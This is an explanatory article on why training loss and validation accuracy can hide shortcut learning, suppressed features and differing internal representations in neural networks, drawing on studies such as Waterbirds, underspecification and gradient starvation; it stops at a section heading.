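# Why training loss can hide failures in what a neural network has learned to represent

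## What training loss and validation accuracy measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Most experiments on this subject use image classification, in which the network takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the weights to lower a penalty on photographs that people have labelled. Practitioners judge the trained network mostly by two numbers. Training loss is the average penalty for the network's outputs on its training data. Validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

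Training loss and validation accuracy measure a network's outputs, not its representation, which is the list of numbers it computes between input and output. A network can score well on both while its representation lacks distinctions needed for other inputs. For example, a bird classifier might identify seabirds by the water behind them, and both scores will look fine as long as the seabirds in the training and validation data are photographed against water.

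### Cross-entropy

For each input the last step of a classifier produces a raw score $z_k$ for every label $k$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training loss is the average of this penalty over the $n$ training examples, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label:

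$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A loss near zero means that the network puts almost all its probability on the right label for almost every training example. The formula doesn't depend on how the network computed those probabilities. It also weights each example by $1/n$, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight in the average.

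Statisticians call $L$ the empirical risk. The chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that it stands in for the expected loss over the whole population of inputs, which people would like to minimise but cannot compute.

### What a validation set adds

Training loss can be a very poor proxy for performance on new data. A lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label has zero training loss but cannot classify a new photograph. Neural networks can come close to being such tables. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78%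 on test images, about what guessing would score. The same network trained on the true labels, again without optional safeguards against overfitting, also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on test images.

When networks memorise random labels, their outputs on unseen images depend largely on their starting weights. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, their accuracy was near chance, and they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Random labels are an extreme case, and networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on unseen images. But the experiment shows that a near-zero training loss does little by itself to determine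 how a network will classify unseen images.

To detect memorization, researchers set aside part of the data as a validation set before training and score the network on it afterwards. A lookup table of the training examples would fail this test. Researchers often hold out two sets, one for choosing between models and a "test set" for the final score, but when both come from the same source as the training data, they can miss the same failures. The accuracy estimate has a known margin of error. For a fixed classifier and $n$ held-out examples, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* puts the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy at no more than $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so about 2,500 examples bring it down to one percentage point or less.

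The margin of error is valid only if the held-out examples represent the population that the estimate is about. A random split of a collection satisfies this condition only for that collection. Dive into Deep Learning describes an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine, and that score was a correct estimate of its accuracy on rendered roads. It failed badly in a real car because it had come to rely on the simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

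### One photograph, layer by layer

Following a photograph through a network helps show what the two scores leave out. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measured what happens at successive points inside ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand labels. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of earlier layers. The last block of layers produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the positions leaves one vector of 2,048 numbers.

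That vector is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Activation space is the space of all such vectors, here with 2,048 dimensions, and each photograph is a point in it. Two photographs lie close together if the network computes nearly the same numbers for both.

For each of the thousand labels, the readout multiplies the 2,048 numbers in the vector by a set of weights and adds up the results to get the raw score that goes into the softmax. This map is linear and its only input is the vector, so two photographs with the same vector get the same answer, however different they look to a person.

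A feature is a property of the input that the representation may encode and the readout may use, such as the shape of a bill or the colour of the background. The representation can encode a feature that the readout doesn't use, so researchers need a test for encoding alone, such as a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, collects its vectors for a set of inputs, and trains a separate linear classifier to predict some property from the vectors. The property need not be one the network was trained on. *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models used to find software flaws, gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of lines in a piece of code.

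In ResNet-50, a linear probe for the image's label is wrong on 99% of validation images when it works from the raw pixels, on 94% after the first block, and on 31% after the last. The label becomes easier for a linear classifier to read with depth, although the later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph, because they compute everything from what the earlier layers pass on. So when a probe fails, it shows that a linear map cannot recover the property from that layer, but the layer may still contain information about it.

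Probes can reveal faults that the loss does not. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately oversized 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. With this bypass, the network trained normally, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers. Probes can also find information in a network's layers that its outputs don't reveal. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that trained on shuffled labels and do poorly on new images, although a probe on their layers recovers the true labels better than the networks themselves do.

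### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Data from the training source are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. No method can cope with every conceivable shift. If all cats became "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", the photographs would look exactly as before and every answer would be wrong. Research on representations concerns milder changes, of roughly four kinds:

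- The inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. A model trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then meets cartoons of them. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The proportions of groups change. Every kind of input was already in the training data, but a rare kind becomes common.
- A correlation breaks. In the training data waterbirds mostly appear over water, and later they do not. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. The shape of the bird is a core feature, which predicts the label in both.
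- New classes appear, for which the readout has no output.

These kinds of shift overlap in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted 12 datasets by a similar scheme and found more than one kind of shift in half of them. In particular, a broken correlation is often a change in proportions, and the same arithmetic then applies to both. For example, if a few of the training photographs show waterbirds on land, the correlation between waterbirds and water breaks when such photographs become common.

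### An average over unequal groups

Suppose a model is right on 99% of a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the remaining 5%. Its validation accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605$$

or 96.05%, which most people would be happy with. Now let the two groups become equally common and leave the model exactly as it is:

$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.695$$

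Accuracy is 69.5%. The original score could not have revealed the problem, since a model that got every member of the small group wrong would still have scored 94.05%. Raising accuracy on that group from 0% to 100% changes the average by only five points.

The remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure. This is worst-group accuracy, and here it is 40%. It has a useful property: accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so no change in proportions can push it below the lowest of them. (The inputs within each group must stay the same, or the guarantee lapses.)

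Gaps of this size occur in real networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard models on three datasets, each with a known shortcut. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background is a shortcut because most of the waterbirds appear over water. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour, and gender is a shortcut because few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a shortcut because they usually indicate a contradiction.

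| Dataset | Smallest group in training data | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in even the worst group, so splitting training accuracy by group would not have revealed a problem. Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that the network learns one shared rule for the examples that fit the shortcut and fits the exceptions individually, after which the loss no longer distinguishes the two. But the individual fits are fragile. When Kumar applied a fixed perturbation to the inputs, predictions flipped far more often on the exceptions than on the examples that fit the shortcut. Using this signal to help rebalance the training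 data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%.

Stopping training early does not fix the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early on Waterbirds, the model's average test accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The model in the table has an average accuracy only 3.5 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because someone must name the groups and find enough examples of each. With 56 examples, the standard deviation of a group's accuracy can be as large as 6.7 percentage points. With two examples, the measured accuracy is close to worthless, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a long search over training settings may select a model that got both right by luck. On a task with two labels, a model that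 guesses at random gets both right one time in four, so the chance that at least one of ten independent guessers does so is about 94%.

No validation score can show a failure on inputs that the validation set does not contain. If the small group is missing from the validation set, the model in the example scores 99% whether it is right on 40% of that group or none of it. Worst-group accuracy is also 99%, because it is the minimum over the groups that are present. Collecting more validation data from the same source only makes the 99% more precise. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture. Its training set had contained no such pictures.

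### Overfitting, suppressed features and collapsed regions

Validation is meant to detect overfitting. An overfitted network has fitted accidental details of its training examples, so its training accuracy is high and its validation accuracy is low, as with the random labels. The Waterbirds result is also partly overfitting, but it is confined to one small group and so barely affects the average accuracy over all groups.

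A suppressed feature is a predictive feature that the model encodes weakly or does not use because another feature already predicts the label. If the background is enough to classify nearly all the birds correctly, learning their shape lowers the training loss very little. Training and validation accuracy are then both high, because the shortcut works equally well on both datasets. The failure appears on data where the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Measurements of the geometry of activation space may also miss it, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cautions about spurious correlations in general.

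A collapsed region is a part of activation space where inputs that should be told apart have nearly the same representation. For example, a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds might give sparrows and finches almost identical vectors. This causes no errors on its task, since both are landbirds, and another network with the same loss might keep them well apart. The collapse becomes a problem when someone wants to use the vectors to tell sparrows from finches. Retraining the readout can help with a suppressed feature if the vector still carries it, but no readout can separate sparrows from finches if their vectors are the same. A high effective rank, which measures how many directions the representations use, does not rule out this kind of collapse for any particular pair of species.

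## Why equal scores do not imply equal representations

Training loss and validation accuracy are averages that depend only on a network's outputs for inputs in the data. Averaging hid the failures on small groups. Networks with equal scores can also arrange the same inputs differently in activation space and behave differently on inputs outside the data, because the scores measure neither.

### The same outputs from different vectors

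Write $h$ for the representation of an input and $W$ for the weights of the readout, so that the raw scores are $z = Wh$. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, replace $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The scores are

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

Every input gets the same scores as before, so the loss and accuracy are the same on any dataset. But the distance between the representations of two inputs changes from $\|h_1 - h_2\|$ to $\|A(h_1 - h_2)\|$, and all such distances are preserved only if $A$ is a rotation or a reflection.

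For example, suppose a network represents a certain waterbird as $(1, 0)$ and a certain landbird as $(0, 1)$, and the readout uses the two numbers directly as scores. The vectors are at right angles and 1.41 apart. Now apply

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, which are 0.1 apart and differ in direction by less than six degrees. The new readout, $A^{-1}$, maps them back to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the classifier is exactly as good as before, although someone who looked only at the vectors might conclude that the network had nearly merged the two birds.

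This change of coordinates does no harm until someone uses the representation for something else. An image search that returns the photographs with the nearest representations could then return different ones. A linear probe with no limit on its weights would absorb $A^{-1}$ into them and do equally well, but one that penalizes large weights might do worse. Effective rank can change too, because $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others.

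An invertible $A$ destroys no information, but a network can also lose information without changing its outputs. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. With two labels there is only one difference, so the readout uses a single direction of activation space. If the representation has 2,048 dimensions, variation in the 2,047 dimensions orthogonal to that direction doesn't affect the probabilities. The bird classifier could therefore merge sparrows and finches without raising its loss.

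### Inputs that the data do not contain

A change of coordinates cannot by itself cause an error, because it does not change the network's output on any input. Errors can appear after a distribution shift because two networks that agree on all the data can still disagree on other inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model of an epidemic. In the model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine only that rate, which is 0.2 a day both for $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and for $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population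 is infected with the ten-day illness, compared with about 4.5% for the two-day illness. If someone fits the model to the early counts by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the arbitrary starting value of $D$.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. They separate this from cases in which a shortcut improves the held-out score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a model has to use the ink to get the best held-out score. Every training run should then have the same defect. Under underspecification, one of the equally good models may work well after the data shift, but nothing in the procedure favors it, and different runs should fail in different ways.

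The team tested this by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They scored the networks on corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

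| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted ones, and the confidence intervals for the correlations included zero. But accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on pixelated images, far more than it varied between networks. Most of that drop was common to all 50 runs, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of it. Changing the seed also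 produces only some of the models that the training procedure could return, so the spread is a conservative estimate of how much they differ.

Two ResNet-50 networks had nearly identical average scores on ordinary images, but they gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Every model's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether the models rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. So models with almost the same test score relied on gender stereotypes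 to very different degrees.

The evidence from medical imaging was more mixed. The scores of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the ordinary test set. The scores of ten models for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could plausibly explain the extra variation in all but one of those types.

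All of these experiments compare outputs. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network whose representations differ by construction. It computes

$$f(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Vx)$$

where $V$ is a matrix of random weights that training never changes, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the readout $\theta$. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two random choices of $V$ lead to the same in-distribution error. Yet the two trained functions differ from each other almost as much as that error allows. For either network there is a small shift, added to every input, that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other network.

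### Fast and slow learners

*Pointer Value Retrieval* compared the learned representations of networks with perfect training accuracy. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) gave networks rows of eleven digits. The leftmost digit in each row points to a position among the other ten. In the simplest version, the answer is the digit at that position. In harder versions, that digit is added to some of its neighbours, and the answer is the last digit of the sum.

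On the harder versions, some networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly and did well on new rows, while others reached it slowly and did badly on new rows. The team compared their hidden layers with centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Two fast networks resembled each other more than a fast network resembled a slow one, even on the slow network's own training rows, all of which it got right. The comparison covers only a few runs, but two different architectures gave the same result.

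Rotating activation space doesn't change centred kernel alignment, but other choices of $A$ can, so a low score could reflect a harmless change of coordinates. Here the networks must differ in more than coordinates, because they give different answers on new rows. An ordinary held-out set reveals that difference, so the experiment is evidence against relying on training accuracy but provides little evidence about validation accuracy.

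Another experiment from the same work used two-by-two grids of handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. Zhang and colleagues kept certain digits out of certain positions during training. For instance, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, although they appeared elsewhere. Two standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the training grids, but their accuracy fell below chance on grids with the excluded placements. During training, the answer was never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer indicated the top right, so the networks learned to give those labels very low scores in that case. Ordinary validation could not have revealed this failure, because a validation set built the same way as the training set would contain no grids with the excluded placements.

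A network can still answer correctly when its training data doesn't determine the answer. In a similar test with rows of digits, the team kept particular combinations of digits out of the positions that determine the answer. Networks that trained successfully still scored 100% on rows with those combinations. The training data didn't determine the answers in either experiment, so other factors must have, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the structure of the task.

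### Language models with the same pretraining loss

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studied it in language models. During pretraining, the models learned to predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero on this task, because more than one word may fit.

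The team generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. They then froze the models and fitted linear probes for other tasks, such as identifying a grammatical category at a given point in a sentence's structure. The table compares three models on text from an artificial grammar, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196.

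| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose representation is the list of correct probabilities for each hidden word. It has the best possible pretraining loss but the lowest probe accuracy of the three models. A large enough transformer could implement it, but ordinary training produced more useful representations. The difference in probe accuracy between the two trained models probably reflects more than a linear change of coordinates, since a linear probe could largely undo such a change.

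Larger models also did better on later tasks than smaller models with nearly the same pretraining loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the text. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, which is smaller for flatter solutions. An ordinarily trained model had a trace of 8.0 and a probe accuracy of 55.7% on a third task, while a model trained to do badly later had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

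Ordinary training uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Because the hidden words are never fully predictable, random differences between batches keep changing the weights even at the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these changes move the weights towards flatter solutions. Their proof that the flattest solution is also the most useful one covers only a very simple network on an artificial language of matching brackets. Their experiments also used simplified text, partly because bringing a model close to the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much computation.

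### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks compared so far produce different outputs on some input or support different later tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that produce the same output for every input in their range but work very differently inside.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from its own small network. The site showed a visitor 15 images to choose from, and an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the weights and structure of the networks behind the chosen ones. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

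The skull network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel draws the skull, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit also produces a number for every pixel, so researchers can draw its activation as a picture too.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from random starting weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 by 256 image, its output looked identical to the original skull.

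The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and the earlier units show irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

The team also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Some weights in the evolved network open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, and the picture still shows a skull. Sweeps of the trained network mostly distort the picture and break its symmetry. The team repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, but in the trained network, a weight that changes the apple's size also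 changes the stem.

Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained networks a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces of computation, such as separate ones for the left and right sides of the skull. It is entangled because features that should vary independently, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

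Since the two networks draw the same picture, the difference does no harm until someone changes the weights, for example by training further. Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture and entanglement would then make learning harder, because small weight changes would break regularities such as symmetry. The sweeps provide suggestive evidence for this, but they change each weight on its own, whereas further training would adjust all the weights together to reduce a loss.

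The trained network might have the same orderly structure as the evolved one, but spread across its units by some matrix $A$. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew the hidden layers along the directions in which activations vary most, which made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull still became distorted. These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely, but they don't rule out a matrix that stretches some directions more than others.

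It is also unclear how much of the difference gradient descent itself causes. The evolved networks started small and grew, and people chose which ones survived, probably favoring regular shapes. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm was given a fixed target image, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals. This suggests that aiming at one target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

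The experiments cover three pictures, with a tiny network for each. The extension to large language models is a hypothesis in a position paper, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten each time. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model added different objects in different ways. Its successor, GPT-4, got such sums right. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have developed a single method of addition, or it may have learned enough separate methods to cover the common cases. Its answers alone may not show which, just as the finished picture does not show which of the two skull networks produced it.

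Later work has developed the hypothesis in theory and produced some indirect evidence about it. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, because accuracy gives no basis for choosing between internal descriptions that fit the observations equally well. He suggests telling these descriptions apart by altering one internal mechanism and checking what else changes, but reports no experiments.

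*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes small recurrent networks, which process evidence step by step. Training only a network's input and output weights produced an entangled representation that no longer separated certain hidden quantities, while training all the weights kept them separate. This shows that training a whole network need not entangle what it represents, though the task is too different from drawing a skull to refute the hypothesis.

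Kumar and colleagues propose testing this more directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, then many more. At some point the network might begin to represent symmetry once for all the skulls, or it might accumulate more fragments while its loss keeps falling.

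## How an easy feature suppresses a harder one

When two features both predict the label, a network can lower its training loss by using either or both. A network trained by gradient descent usually relies most on the feature that lowers the loss fastest, and the drop in loss then slows learning of the other feature.

### One error term for every feature

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in which this happens. It has no hidden layers, only a linear readout that turns the input directly into a score, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Write the two labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The margin is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. With two labels, cross-entropy becomes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and a gradient step on one example changes the weight $w_j$ by

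$$\Delta w_j = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} \cdot y x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, and it is the same for every weight. Once any feature makes it small, all the updates become small, including those for features that the classifier has hardly begun to use.

For example, suppose every input is $(3y, 1y)$. The first entry is a shortcut, such as the background, and the second is the core feature, such as the bird's shape. Either entry predicts the label $y$ perfectly in the training data. Each training step adds three times as much to the first weight as to the second, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1.

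At weights $(3, 1)$ the margin is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. The shortcut supplies nine tenths of it, because its size counts twice: it makes the weight grow faster, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by the larger entry. The loss is about 0.00005, and the update factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.00005. The same classifier behaves very differently when the shortcut changes:

| Input | Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
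|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |
| Shortcut removed | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Shortcut reversed | −8 | 0.03% | 8.0 |

With the shortcut reversed, every answer is wrong. Validation data from the training source would still give 100% accuracy.

Longer training barely helps. If the steps are small, the core feature's weight takes about 22,000 times as long to grow from 1 to 2 as it took to grow from 0 to 1. Without the shortcut, the core feature would need a weight of 10 to reach the same loss, and gradient descent would take about ten times as many steps to get there as it took with both features. With the shortcut present, that many steps raise the core feature's weight only to about 1.2.

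### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended this reasoning to neural networks. They analysed very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights during training. In that setting they could split what the network learns into separate directions, which they call features. A feature's strength $s_i$ measures how much the outputs on the training set move when the weights change along its direction. The response $z_j^*$ measures how much the trained network uses feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

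$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In words, making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network using feature $j$ less, although feature $j$ itself has not changed. Logistic regression on two entries behaves in the same way. If the shortcut's size rises from 3 to 4, the core feature's weight at a margin of 10 drops from 1 to 0.59. (Strictly, the formal definition would count those two entries as one feature, because they never vary separately.)

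Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in a simplified case with two labels, two features of unequal strength, and cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. The features must also be coupled, meaning that they occur in the same training examples. If each feature had its own examples, the error on the weaker feature's examples would stay high until the network learned that feature.

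They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. In one version of the data, only a curved boundary could separate the groups. In the other, the points were shifted slightly, which made just enough room for a straight boundary. On the shifted data, the network used the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position, even though this put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, another optimiser and several standard safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

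The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output score, which discourages very confident answers. In the simplified analysis, this penalty removes the coupling between features completely.

One test of spectral decoupling used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled by whether the digit is below five. The dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a network that read every digit correctly would match the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training data but only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Spectral decoupling reached 70.0% and 68.4%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on grey digits.

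The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, the networks with and without the penalty were both right 9.4% of the time. But the network with the penalty had also learned enough about shape to outweigh the colour on coloured digits. This result has two weaknesses as evidence about suppression. Colour was the better predictor in training, so the network had a reason to use it even without starvation. The researchers also chose the training settings using the test data, which isn't possible when the shift is unknown.

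On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant used for this task had four settings to tune.

Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature still predicts the label after training, ignoring weaker ones may protect the network against overfitting.

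### Simplicity bias

A feature can be easy because it is large, like the first entry in the example, or because a simple boundary is enough to use it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by counting the thresholds a classifier needs if it uses that feature alone. A linear feature needs one threshold, with one class above it and the other below. In a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five bands of values, so the classifier needs four.

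They built inputs from one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any of which alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised a feature by replacing its values in the test inputs with values from other inputs, leaving the other features unchanged. They then measured the AUC, which scores how well the network ranks one class above the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

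Randomising the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all 49 slab features together left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's scores. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a wider network. When the linear feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the slabs. The test shows that the outputs did not depend on the slab features, but it does not show whether a probe could still read those features from the hidden layers.

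The team found the same pattern in images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The gradient helps explain why an easy feature suppresses a harder one. Suppose one class always has the value 0 on a three-slab feature and the other has −1 or +1 equally often. In the update formula, the product $y x_j$ is then zero for the first class and averages to zero for the second. For a linear feature with values of −1 and +1, the product is +1 on every example. At the start of training, the weights on the linear feature therefore get a consistent update, while those on the slab feature get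 almost none. The network has to combine several hidden units to use the slab feature, and it has usually reduced the error with the linear feature before that happens. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, showing that after a few steps its test error is close to zero and its weights on the slab feature have barely changed.

This failure is more severe than the one in the two-entry example, where the core feature had some weight and gave the right answer once the shortcut was gone. In this case, the network's accuracy falls to chance when the simple feature is randomised.

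Simplicity bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the linear feature carried no information about the label in 10% of examples, so a network using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features had seven slabs each and still predicted the label perfectly. Networks reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on test data, and randomising the linear feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained without that feature learned the slabs and scored 100%. The team had searched over four training settings and picked the best networks by validation accuracy. A practitioner who saw only the 95% could not have told that the same inputs allowed 100%.

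Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help, because every network used the same simple feature. Networks trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause mistakes, also didn't use the complex features. All of this evidence comes from artificial datasets, and the researchers conjecture that it extends to natural data.

### Fitting the exceptions from noise

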